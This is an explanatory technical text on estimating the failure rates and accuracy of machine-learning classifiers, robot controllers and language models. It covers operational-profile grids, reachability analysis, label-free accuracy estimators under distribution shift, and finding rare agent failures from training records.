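Measuring λᵢ requires the correct label for every input tried, and labelling them all by hand would be expensive. The method therefore makes each cell so small that all inputs in it should have the same label. This relies on an earlier observation that, in common image datasets, images of different classes are always at least some minimum distance apart, where distance is the largest difference in any one coordinate, such as the brightness of one pixel.

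Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the method on points in a square with sides of length 1, from a challenge set by the rail company Siemens Mobility. They estimated the minimum distance between classes at 0.004013 and chose cells with sides of 0.004, which gives a 250 by 250 grid. The procedure is:

1. Estimate each cell's share of the operating distribution. Kernel density estimation places a smooth bump over every data point and adds up the bumps. The height at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's area, gives wᵢ.
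2. Choose the cell's label. A cell that contains data points takes their label. In an empty cell, the classifier labels some random points and the majority label counts as correct. If a cell contains points with different labels, set λᵢ to 1.
3. In the remaining cells, draw random points evenly from the cell. The share that the classifier labels differently from the cell's label is λᵢ.
4. Multiply and add up.

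The method's weak point is the rule for empty cells, which uses the classifier's own predictions to evaluate it. If the classifier gives the same wrong label throughout an empty cell, λᵢ comes out as zero. The method assumes that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell, which Zhao and colleagues call a strong assumption if it performs really badly in some regions.

They also tried two artificial datasets of the same kind:

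| Dataset | Ordinary test error | Estimate from cells | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 1.80% | 0.49% | 62,500 |
| Sparse artificial data | 8.00% | 0.83% | 62,500 |
| Dense artificial data | 0.79% | 0.52% | 250,000 |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the low estimates to robustness, meaning that these classifiers rarely change their answer within a cell. But the method assumes that the data represent actual use, and in that case the ordinary test error already estimates the same probability. Robustness alone is not enough to explain an estimate of 0.83% when the classifier mislabelled 8% of test points, and an assessor should not accept that estimate. Self-marking in empty cells would produce such a gap, which is widest where the data are sparsest.

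The confidence bounds don't reveal the problem. For the Siemens points, the printed upper bound is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. The formula gives this bound only if the printed variance of 0.000004 is actually a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound should be about 0.88%, which is still less than half the test error.

Each cell took 0.04 seconds, so the Siemens grid takes about 42 minutes if a computer works through it one cell at a time.

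### Why a grid cannot cover photographs

Yoshioka and Hashimoto's grid was manageable because each point has only two coordinates. With 21 values for each coordinate, they had 441 points to test. But their point-mass agent observes 20 numbers. A grid with 21 values for each of those would have 21²⁰, or about 3 × 10²⁶, cells, and checking them at 0.04 seconds per cell would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ years. A 32 by 32 colour photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so a grid with only two values for each would have about 10⁹²⁵ cells.

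These counts overstate how many cells need testing, because most cells never occur in use. The agent's 20 numbers, for example, include five successive positions, which must be close together because its speed is limited. Nobody has a list of the cells that can occur, so the substitutes for a grid are ways of guessing which ones can.

### Working in a compressed space

For images, Zhao and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a generative model that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds an approximation of the image from them. They divided the compressed space into cells, estimated the share of images that fall in each cell, and tested only the cells with the largest shares. They rebuilt many images from each of these cells and measured how often small random changes to the pixels led to a wrong label.

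| | Handwritten digits | Small colour photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers after compression | 8 | 16 |
| Cells tested | 170,000 | 23,000 |
| Seconds per cell | 0.43 | 6.74 |
| Total time, one cell at a time | 20 hours | 43 hours |
| Ordinary test error | 2.35% | 8.53% |
| Estimate from cells | 3.65% | 23.4% |

Here the estimates are higher than the test errors, probably because of the pixel changes. The method treats all changes up to a certain size as equally likely, but real camera noise may be much milder or have a different pattern. The rebuilt images are also blurrier than the originals. The 23.4% failure rate therefore applies to blurred images with added noise, and it would match the failure rate in use only if the camera produced similar images.

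Compression makes it practical to estimate the operating distribution, but Zhao and colleagues point out that it doesn't reduce the number of cells to check, because robustness has to be measured on the actual pixels. Even the compressed space is too large to search completely. Ten intervals for each of 16 numbers give 10¹⁶ cells, which would take about two billion years to check at 6.74 seconds each.

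They suggest testing enough cells to hold, for example, 99% of the estimated distribution, and counting everything else as a failure. This adds at most one percentage point to the estimate, which is acceptable for many uses. But the 99% comes from the same data, so, as with importance weighting, the estimate misses any condition absent from the data, such as fog. The worst-case allowance for untested cells hardly covers such conditions. The autoencoder may also be unable to reconstruct a foggy image.

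### Sampling cells around real images

Dong and colleagues replaced the compressed grid with a random sample of images from the dataset. They compressed and rebuilt each one, measured the error rate in a small neighbourhood around it, and took a weighted average.

Sampling makes the method practical but brings back the limits of ordinary testing. By the 3/n rule, a sample of 1,000 images could easily miss a kind of image that makes up less than about 0.3% of use. Checking thousands of variations around each sampled image does not help. The confidence bound accounts only for the chance selection of images, not for uncertainty about the weights, which produced half the variance in the road-camera example.

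The weighting itself is questionable. If the dataset represents actual use, common kinds of image already appear more often in a random sample, so weighting each image by its estimated density counts their frequency twice. For example, if two kinds of image make up 90% and 10% of use and occupy equal volumes of the compressed space, the rare kind gets 1.2% of the total weight instead of 10%. A plain average would be correct for such a dataset.

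Dong and colleagues also compared ordinary classifiers with adversarially trained ones, which learn from images altered to fool them. For the small colour photographs, adversarial training raised the test error from 8.5% to 16.3% but lowered the estimated misclassification probability, so the choice of classifier depends on which measure is used. The ordinary classifier is probably better for a camera with little noise, and the adversarially trained one may be better if the pixels vary as much as the method assumes.

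The same comparison on two vehicles gave mixed results. A simulated underwater vehicle had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its own docking cage. Each image consisted of 196,608 numbers, which the autoencoder reduced to eight. Adversarial training lowered the estimated misclassification probability. On a real ground robot recognising five traffic signs, adversarial training reduced the detection score from 0.99 to 0.80 out of 1, and the score for the one-way sign from 0.99 to 0.52. Dong and colleagues concluded that such a large loss of accuracy could make the robot less reliable.

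In both vehicle studies the estimates stabilised as the sample grew, but more samples don't correct a wrong weight or an unrealistic noise model. For the underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues removed images with more than one labelled object, so the estimate doesn't cover cluttered scenes, where recognition may be harder.

### Following a controller from its starting states

Cells suit a robot controller better than an image classifier in one respect. They need to cover only the starting states, because the policy and the physics determine what happens afterwards. *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) applies this to an underwater vehicle that steers itself into a docking cage. A starting state is unsafe if the vehicle could hit the cage from there, so nobody has to guess a label for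 an empty cell.

A single simulated run can't show that a whole cell is safe, so Dong and colleagues use reachability analysis, which follows a box of states all at once:

1. Begin with a box that contains the measured starting state and every state within the sensor's margin of error.
2. Compute a range that contains every action the policy could choose in the box.
3. Use a model of the vehicle and its surroundings to compute a new box that contains every possible next state.
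4. Repeat until the run ends. If any box overlaps the cage, count the start as unsafe.

The failure probability is again a weighted sum, now over cells of starting states. (Dong and colleagues label this sum "reliability", although a higher value means more failures.)

The boxes are always larger than the set of reachable states, because computing that set exactly is impractical, and the excess accumulates from step to step. With a tool called POLAR, it grew so fast that almost every starting point looked unsafe. Dong and colleagues improved the calculation for a common type of network unit that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. These units need to be approximated only when the range of possible inputs includes zero. The change made the boxes tighter and cut the average computing time from 128.5 to 6.7 seconds on one processor core.

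In a test with 500 starting states, the method gave a more pessimistic result than ordinary simulated runs. This is expected, because a box can overlap the cage even if no real run would hit the cage. A "safe" verdict is strong evidence because it applies to every state in the starting box, if the model of the vehicle and its surroundings is right. An "unsafe" verdict might only mean that the boxes grew too much. The weighted sum is therefore more useful as a cautious upper limit on how often the vehicle will crash than as a forecast.

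Dong and colleagues say that their method is limited by its need for a complete model of the environment and that it remains difficult to scale up. They also partly determined the operating distribution themselves, by starting the vehicle at random points in a tank. For safety, they ran the real vehicle only from starting points already verified as safe, so those trials could not show how many of the "unsafe" verdicts were false alarms.

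### Named slices for language models

Text has no obvious coordinates to divide into intervals, so recent work on language models uses slices, which are groups of tasks defined by a name, such as "basic Python programming". *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) keeps the weighted sum and replaces cells with slices. Xingyu Zhao, who led the first classifier study, is a co-author.

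They tested four models on two sets of programming tasks and two sets of reading questions. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answered 90.9% of the yes/no reading questions correctly but only 55.2% of the multiple-choice ones. The smaller GPT-4o mini got 82.0% of the multiple-choice questions right, so GPT-4o's low score may be partly due to how the answers were collected or marked. If 90% of a user's reading questions are yes/no and the rest are multiple-choice, GPT-4o answers 87.3% correctly. With the proportions reversed, it answers 58.8% correctly, and the chance of ten correct answers in a row drops from 26% to 0.5%.

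Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues set the weights in proportion to the size of each dataset but warn that this is no substitute for data on real use. They also assume that every task starts in a fresh session, which rules out agents that remember earlier tasks.

Because a slice may contain few test results, the paper reports a range instead of a single estimate. In its example, a coin lands heads 3 times in 10 tosses. An assessor's earlier beliefs count as extra imaginary tosses, here 1 to 3 heads and 1 to 3 tails. The estimated probability of heads then lies between 4/14 and 6/14, or 29% and 43%. The paper prints 31% to 38%, which is too narrow for those beliefs. Because the slices are related, results from one programming slice also affect the estimate for another.

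In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) divided the inputs of a system that reads the official hazard statements for chemicals into two slices, one for substances with a single hazard statement and one for substances with several. They assumed that these slices made up 20% and 80% of use, and compared three models working alone with a majority vote among the three. The estimated failure probability was between 0.05% and 3.6% for the best model alone, and between 3.6% and 6.2% for the vote.

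Allowing the 20% share to vary between 5% and 35% increased the width of the vote's range from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. The small number of test cases mattered much more. The test covered only nine substances, with ten runs each, and the calculation treated repeated runs as independent. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances instead of runs, the vote's range became 4.8% to 40.7% and overlapped the best model's range, so the test can't show whether the vote or the best model is more reliable.

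Their slices also depend on the number of hazard statements, which is part of what the system is supposed to find out, so an operator couldn't assign a new substance to a slice without already knowing the answer. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest using something visible in the input instead, such as molecule size.

A slice is also much less uniform than a cell is meant to be. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, changed one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Converting prompts into lists of numbers and grouping nearby ones would not solve this, because two prompts can be close together without asking for the same thing. Zhao proposes estimating how often real users phrase a request in each way and averaging over those phrasings within each slice. This proposal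 still needs validation, and it requires records of what users write, which are often incomplete or private.

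## Estimating a classifier's accuracy when no labels arrive

Measuring a classifier's failure rate requires correct labels for inputs like those in use, but those labels may arrive late or never. A music service that predicts which subscribers will leave has to wait weeks to find out whether it was right, and the operators of a coastal radar may never be able to confirm what it detected. Without these labels, an operator has only an older labelled set, the new inputs, and the classifier's predictions for them.

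Reinforcement learning researchers face a related problem when they want to know how well a new policy would perform before running it. Off-policy evaluation estimates the new policy's return (its total reward over a run) from logs of an old policy.

### Weighting logged runs

The method applies importance weighting to whole runs. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) gives the standard weight:

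weight of a run = the product, over all its steps, of (new policy's probability of the logged action) ÷ (old policy's probability of it)

The average of weight × return over the logged runs estimates the new policy's return.

Suppose the old policy turns left or right with equal probability at each step, and the new one turns left 60% of the time. Each left turn multiplies a run's weight by 1.2, the ratio of the two probabilities, and each right turn multiplies it by 0.8. A run of 100 left turns has a weight of 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 80 million, while a run with 50 turns each way has a weight of 0.13. The weights average 1 over all possible runs, but more than half of the total comes from the 3% of runs with at least 60 left turns. As a result, 1,000 logged runs are about as informative as 20 runs of the new policy. If each run had 1,000 steps, even a trillion logged runs would be far too few.

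*Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the number of runs needed can grow exponentially with the length of each run. A common refinement weights each reward only by the actions that came before it, but *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) found that this doesn't always reduce the variance. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) avoids the long product by comparing how often each policy visits each state, but those frequencies aren't in the log and have to be estimated.

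### One decision, but an unknown weight

A classifier labels each photograph once, so reweighting its results doesn't require multiplying probability ratios over many steps, as it can in reinforcement learning. However, the inputs change while the model stays the same, so the weights depend on the ratio between new and old input frequencies. This ratio has to be estimated, as in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, because the probability of a photograph occurring can't be logged the way an old policy's action probabilities can.

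One way is to train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it trains on equal numbers of both and gives input x a probability d(x) of being new, then:

w(x) = d(x) ÷ (1 − d(x))

An input with an 80% probability of being new gets a weight of 4. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) estimates weights with a simple classifier of this kind and caps them at 5 so that a few examples can't dominate the result. The method fails if the second classifier separates old from new perfectly, because then no old input resembles the new ones. This can happen when the new photographs come from a different camera.

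A cruder version compares old and new inputs only by the model's confidence. It sorts both into confidence bins and weights each bin by its share of the new inputs divided by its share of the old ones. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) used this version as a baseline for its method, thresholded confidence.

### Four estimates from the same photographs

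Suppose the road-camera classifier gets 900 of 1,000 labelled validation photographs right. The camera then moves to a foggier street and takes 1,000 new photographs, which nobody labels. For simplicity, the classifier's confidence takes only three values.

| Confidence | Validation photographs | Right answers | New photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 700 | 686 | 500 |
| 0.90 | 200 | 160 | 250 |
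| 0.60 | 100 | 54 | 250 |

**Importance weighting** scores each validation example w(x) if the classifier's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, then averages the scores. With one weight per confidence level, the estimated accuracy is 0.5 × 98% + 0.25 × 80% + 0.25 × 54% = 82.5%.

**Average confidence** estimates accuracy as the classifier's mean confidence on the new photographs, here 87.0%. But on the validation set its mean confidence was 93.3% and its accuracy only 90%, so this classifier is overconfident.

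**Difference of confidences** corrects for that by subtracting the drop in mean confidence from the validation accuracy: 90% − (93.3% − 87.0%) = 83.7%.

**Thresholded confidence** takes three steps:

1. Measure the error rate on the validation set, here 10%.
2. Find the cut-off t below which the same share of validation examples falls. The 100 photographs with confidence 0.60 make up exactly 10%, so t can be 0.75.
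3. Count the new photographs above t. There are 750 of them, so the estimated accuracy is 75%.

The cut-off does not identify which answers are wrong. The classifier was right on 54 of the 100 validation photographs below it and wrong on another 54 above it. These two groups cancel out on the validation set, and the method relies on them to also cancel out on new data.

If accuracy at each confidence level is unchanged, the 82.5% from importance weighting is correct and 75% is too low. But networks often stay confident on unfamiliar inputs while their accuracy falls. Thresholded confidence lowers its estimate more when confidence drops, which is probably part of why it did better in tests.

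In 2022, Garg and colleagues found the method two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. On newly collected versions of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, its estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. Both figures are for classifiers whose confidence was recalibrated on the validation set. The method's errors were much larger, between 6.6 and 18.3 points depending on the dataset, when the new photographs showed unfamiliar varieties within the same classes.

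### Agreement between two networks

A different estimator uses a second network f′, trained in the same way as the first network f but from a different random start:

estimated accuracy = share of new inputs on which f(x) = f′(x)

*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that the rate at which two networks disagreed was close to their error rate on several sets of small images, even when both had trained on the same data. In that case the true error was usually between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement. It isn't obvious why the two rates should be so close, since two networks that are each wrong on 10% of photographs could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of them.

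They proved that the error rate and the disagreement rate are equal on average if the ensemble of all networks that such training could produce is calibrated. For example, if 80% of the networks in a calibrated ensemble answer "pedestrian" on each of a set of photographs, 80% of those photographs show a pedestrian. A randomly chosen network is then wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and two randomly chosen networks disagree with the same probability.

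Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this is circular in practice, because checking calibration on new data requires the missing labels. They also found that calibration got worse where the networks disagreed more, which is where the estimate matters most. Jiang and colleagues had themselves found that, with pretrained networks, the equality held approximately for most shifts between photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, but failed for some, such as when networks trained on photographs had to classify sketches.

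*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) estimates accuracy on new data from how often pairs of networks agree, which can be measured without labels. Across many networks, accuracy on new data often rises in a straight line with accuracy on old data, and agreement between pairs tends to follow the same line. If the agreement points form a line, an operator can use it to convert a network's accuracy on old data into an estimate for new data. The paper doesn't claim that the pattern is universal, and a straight line for agreement doesn't prove that accuracy follows it.

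### The same inputs can have different labels

No amount of unlabelled data makes these estimates reliable without further assumptions. Suppose a clinic's classifier predicts flu for every patient with a fever and no flu for everyone else. In the clinic's old records, 20% of patients had flu. Of the patients with flu, 80% had a fever, compared with 10% of those without flu, so the classifier was right 88% of the time. Now 66% of patients arrive with a fever, and no flu test results are available.

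| What changed | Patients with flu | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| There is a flu outbreak | 80% | 82% |
| The clinic admits more patients with fever | 46% | 76% |
| A different virus has replaced flu | 0% | 34% |

The classifier receives the same inputs and gives the same answers in all three cases. Adding more patients would make the 66% estimate more precise, but would not show which row applies.

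Garg and colleagues proved more generally that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on new data can be determined only if the assumptions, the old labelled data and the new inputs together determine how likely each label is for each new input. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar result for models that output a list of possible labels.

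Two common assumptions are strong enough to give an answer. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input does not. This is the second row, and importance weighting gives the right answer there. Under label shift, the class proportions change but the inputs within each class look the same, as in the flu outbreak. The operator can then solve for the share q of patients with flu:

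0.66 = 0.8 × q + 0.1 × (1 − q), so q = 0.8

Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, instead start from the classifier's most confident answers and update the class proportions one input at a time. They point out that under pure label shift, accuracy can't fall below the classifier's accuracy on its worst class, which is 80% here. If a different virus has replaced flu, though, the equation still gives 80% flu and 82% accuracy, when the true accuracy is 34%.

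*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the labels and a few input features to shift together, and proves when accuracy can still be determined. The operator has to decide whether such an assumption is reasonable, and can't tell from the unlabelled data alone.

### Tests on images and radar

In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the main estimators in 18 settings, from handwritten digits to satellite photographs. They trained several types of network, saved them at different points in training, and used the true labels of the shifted images only to check the estimates.

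Li, Zhao and colleagues' own method uses CLIP, an outside model trained on a wide range of captioned images. It rescales CLIP's probabilities to resemble the classifier's, blends the two with more weight on whichever is more confident, and scores each image by how well the classifier matches the blend. It then converts the scores into an estimated error rate, using a cut-off chosen as in thresholded confidence. The estimates were off by 6.5 points on average. When they replaced CLIP with random predictions, the average error rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly better than ordinary thresholded confidence, so CLIP's knowledge accounts for only part of the result.

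Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, studied a harder kind of shift, using data from a coastal radar that observed buoys and passing ships for three days as the sea changed. They trained eight detectors, each on one of 71 recordings, and tested each detector on the other 70. Most of these 560 tests had low true error rates, so severe failures would have little effect on an ordinary average. Zang and colleagues therefore grouped the tests by true error rate and gave each group equal weight.

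The table gives average estimation errors in percentage points. The radar and image figures are averaged differently, so they are not directly comparable.

| Estimator | Images | Radar, two classes | Radar, five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 13.8 | 32.0 | 36.0 |
| Average confidence | 12.3 | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| Difference of confidences | 12.7 | 31.5 | 35.1 |
| Agreement | 14.9 | not tested | not tested |
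| Thresholded confidence | 8.5 | 27.1 | 31.8 |
| Thresholded optimal transport | 6.7 | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| Blend with CLIP | 6.5 | not tested | not tested |

In rough seas the detectors could be wrong with high confidence, so every estimator based on confidence missed the worst failures. Optimal transport also uses the class proportions in the validation set. Suppose 20% of validation echoes came from targets, and the detector now answers "no target" with 99% confidence for each of 100 new echoes. Average confidence implies an error rate of 1%. Optimal transport has to match the 100 answers to 20 "target" labels and 80 "no target" labels, keeping the total gap between the stated probabilities and the labels as small as possible. The gap is 0.99 for 20 of the answers and 0.01 for the other 80, so the estimated error rate is the average gap, 20.6%. The thresholded version counts the matches whose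 gap exceeds a cut-off instead of averaging the gaps.

The 20.6% error estimate is almost exactly right if 20 targets are really there, but wrong if the ships have left, because the detector is then making no mistakes. Zang and colleagues assume that class proportions stay roughly constant, which is more plausible for moored buoys than for a busy harbour. A closely related estimator had a much smaller advantage on images, so the radar result may not carry over to other tasks.

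Errors also differ widely among the image datasets behind these averages. On handwritten digits, average confidence was off by only 2.0 points, while the blend with CLIP was off by 12.4. Results vary between studies too. On a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 photographs, thresholded confidence was off by about 3 points for Garg and colleagues but by more than 12 for Li, Zhao and colleagues. The second study included partly trained networks, which may explain some of the gap. An operator should therefore test an estimator on past shifts in their own data for which labels have since arrived.

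### Rare classes

A classifier can have high overall accuracy even if it misses every case of a rare disease. Classifiers trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident when they predict common classes and underconfident when they predict rare ones, and a single cut-off can't correct both. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) therefore fits a separate correction for each predicted class. Across three image classification tasks and 197 shifts, using a separate cut-off for each predicted class reduced the average error of thresholded confidence from 4.4 to 3.5 points. One task was to recognise skin lesions in images from seven collections that the classifier had not trained on.

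Estimates of sensitivity, the share of real cases in a class that the classifier catches, were much less accurate. Separate corrections reduced their error, averaged over several methods, from 20.4 to 15.0 points. An error of that size is too large for a hospital that needs to know whether sensitivity is 90% or 80%.

### When the data pipeline is at fault

Leest and colleagues studied a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening suddenly falls, subscribers may be losing interest, in which case more will leave. Or the software that combines the data may have failed and filled in zeros for people who listen as much as ever.

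Leest and colleagues simulated both and measured how far each method's estimate was from the model's true F1 score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted departures that were real with the share of real departures that the model predicted.

| What happened | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| More subscribers with little activity | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
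| Activity recorded as zero for half of subscribers | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting treats the zeros as real, so it gives extra weight to subscribers in the old data who had stopped listening, many of whom left. Optimal transport, which works differently here than in the radar study, pairs each new record with an old one and keeps the old label, as though only the recording had changed. Each method did well for one cause but worse than assuming no change for the other, and neither worked when both causes were present.

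The proposed solution reproduces the two changes separately. Engineers copy the known fault onto old labelled records, for example by deleting the same share of values. They then reweight the records using only data that the fault did not affect, run the model, and compare its predictions with the known labels. Across twelve public datasets with simulated missing values, the estimated F1 score was off by 0.026 on average, compared with 0.040 for importance weighting. But Leest and colleagues created the faults themselves and mostly assumed that engineers had identified all of them.

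They also followed the music service's model over twelve simulated weeks, with labels arriving 37 days late. The new method had a lower average error than importance weighting but missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled. The simulated faults were not responsible, and the cause is unknown.

### Changed labels and changed behaviour

Each estimator depends on something staying the same after the shift.

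| Estimator | What has to hold | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Similar inputs have the same labels as before, and the old data cover all new inputs | A new virus causes the same symptoms |
| Average confidence | Confidence matches accuracy on the new inputs | The network stays confident in fog |
| Difference of confidences | The gap between confidence and accuracy is unchanged | Overconfidence grows |
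| Thresholded confidence | The share of inputs below the cut-off equals the error rate | More errors occur at high confidence |
| Agreement | The ensemble is calibrated on the new inputs | Both networks make the same mistake |
| Optimal transport on outputs | Class proportions are unchanged | Ships leave the area |

None of these methods can detect a change in what a label means. Suppose a city decides that people pushing bicycles now count as pedestrians. The photographs and the classifier's answers stay the same, so every accuracy estimate does too. If 3% of photographs show only such people and the classifier still answers "no pedestrian", its accuracy has dropped by 3 percentage points. The operator can correct for this by relabelling the validation set under the new definition, but only if someone reports the change.

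The model's decisions can also affect later outcomes and inputs. If the music service offers a discount to everyone the model predicts will leave, the discount will persuade some of them to stay. Subscribers with the same records as before then have different outcomes, which makes importance weighting invalid. The discounts also appear in the next month's payment data, so the model's inputs depend partly on its earlier predictions. Because the decisions about each subscriber are now linked over time, evaluating a replacement classifier is again an off-policy problem, with products of ratios over many months. The company can limit these problems by withholding the discount from a small random group and recording what they do.

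### Acting on the estimate

For many operators, the best use of a label-free estimate is to decide when to buy labels. If a classifier's true accuracy is 85%, checking n randomly chosen answers gives an estimate with an average error of about 0.8 × √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ n). This is 6.5 percentage points with 19 labels, which matches the best average in the image table, and 2 points with 200. Label-free estimates are therefore most useful when an operator can't get even a few dozen labels in time, or needs a separate figure for every hour or every site. The labelled examples have to be a random sample of the new inputs. Labelling only low-confidence photographs may help with retraining, but it would make the classifier look less accurate than it is.

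A large drop in estimated accuracy is a good reason to investigate, but a steady estimate is weak evidence that accuracy has held, because the confidence-based estimators in the radar study continued to overestimate performance while detectors were failing badly. Zang and colleagues want to retrain a detector only when its estimated performance drops substantially, because retraining is costly and can add errors if the new labels are poor.

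If the cause is a data fault, repairing it is usually better than retraining. The size of a fault is a poor guide to its importance. In week 6 of the music service simulation, many subscriber profiles were missing, but restoring them would have helped little, while correcting a faulty table of payment types would have helped most.

An operator can also replace the model with a fallback, such as human review, until labels arrive. Suppose the fallback is right 80% of the time. If the classifier's estimated accuracy falls from 90% to 82%, and such estimates are typically off by 6.5 points, the operator can't tell which option is more accurate. An estimate of 60% would justify switching immediately.

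## Predicting failures from the failures of weaker systems

Checking a few dozen random answers gives a rough idea of a classifier's accuracy if it errs 15% of the time. The same check is useless for a system that fails once in 100,000 runs, because it will almost certainly find no failures. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind therefore looked at failures from earlier in the agent's training. Agents fail much more often during training than afterwards, and the early failures may show which situations are still dangerous for the finished agent.

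### Learning from the training record

The experiments used two kinds of simulated agent. One controls a humanoid body that has to stay standing, and fails if the humanoid's head drops too low. The other drives a car round a track and fails if the car hits a wall. Each run, or episode, starts from a random condition: a pose for the humanoid or a track shape for the car.

The typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, and training had taken fewer than 300,000. A network would need many examples of falls to learn to recognise dangerous poses, and collecting them would take millions of episodes.

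Uesato and colleagues trained a network on records of the agent's training episodes, which included many falls. The network learned to predict the probability of failure from an episode's starting condition, the stage of training, and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions. They left out episodes from the beginning of training, when the agent failed very often.

A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose the probability of failure is the product of two numbers, one for how dangerous the start is and one for how weak the agent is. If an early agent is 100 times weaker than the finished one, its record contains 100 times as many failures for learning which starts are dangerous. The finished agent's weakness is hard to estimate because it rarely fails, but an error in that number multiplies every prediction by the same factor. The method only needs the relative danger of the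 starts, which such an error doesn't change.

### Searching for a failure

With a perfect predictor, the quickest way to find a failure would be to run the agent repeatedly from the single most dangerous start. A real predictor's highest score may be a mistake, so Uesato and colleagues used a more cautious procedure:

1. Draw 10,000 random poses (or 1,000 random tracks) and score them all with the predictor, which takes very little computing time.
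2. Run the agent from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure.
3. If the agent succeeds, draw a new set and try again.

They tested five agents of each kind. The table gives the median for each.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure at random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in episodes | 198 times | 3,100 times |
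| Time to find a failure at random | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time with the predictor, including its training | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |

Drawing ten times as many poses per round reduced the number of episodes for the humanoid from 33 to 11, so the predictor's top scores were usually informative.

A simpler method is to retry the starts that caused failures in training. For the humanoid, this took a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, but one of the five agents no longer failed from any of its old starts. None of the driving agents failed on the few old tracks that also belonged to the test distribution. An agent can evidently learn to handle the cases it met in training and still fail on similar ones. The predictor can find those similar cases because it learns what dangerous starts have in common.

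Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, also trained a classifier on failures from training, but used it to alter a test's starting conditions step by step until the classifier rated failure as likely. On parking, walking and driving tasks, this found 50% more failures than Uesato and colleagues' method of choosing from random draws, and the failures were more varied. Varied failures are more useful to a developer because repeats of the same failure reveal only one fault.

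### Estimating the failure rate with the square-root rule

Finding a failure doesn't show how common failures are. To estimate that, Uesato and colleagues combined the predictor with importance weighting, and they proved that the estimate has the lowest variance when

share of tests given to start x ∝ (how often x occurs in use) × √(probability of failure from x)

Suppose a simulated car meets only two kinds of track.

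| | Plain tracks | Tracks with sharp bends |
|---|---|---|
| Share of use | 90% | 10% |
| Probability of failure | 0.01% | 1% |
| Square root of that probability | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Share of use × square root | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| Share of tests | 47% | 53% |
| Weight of each result | 1.9 | 0.19 |

The true failure rate is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.109%. The weighted tests give the same figure on average and reach the same precision as random testing with a third as many runs.

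It may seem more natural to sample in proportion to the failure probability itself. In this example that would be exactly as imprecise as random testing. Only 8% of the tests would go to plain tracks, and each rare failure there would have a weight of about 11, so the estimate would jump whenever one occurred. The square root is a compromise between testing where failures are likely and testing where the car spends its time. (If the start completely determined the outcome, every probability would be 0 or 1, which are their own square roots, and the rule would test only the starts that fail.)

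Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% probability took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for the driving agent, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are far smaller than those for the search. A search can stop at the first fall it finds, while an estimate of the rate has to cover every common way of falling.

The estimates were also useful for choosing between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent saved at different points in training. In random testing, 36 of them never failed, so a developer could not have told which of the 36 was most reliable. Using the weighted estimates to choose gave a version more than three times as reliable as a blind pick from the 36. Simply choosing the last version would not have been a good alternative, because reliability did not rise steadily during training.

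### If the finished agent fails in new ways

The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the finished agent's failures. Uesato and colleagues say the method is not sufficient if the two kinds of failure look nothing alike. The search could then waste its episodes on starting conditions that the finished agent has learned to handle.

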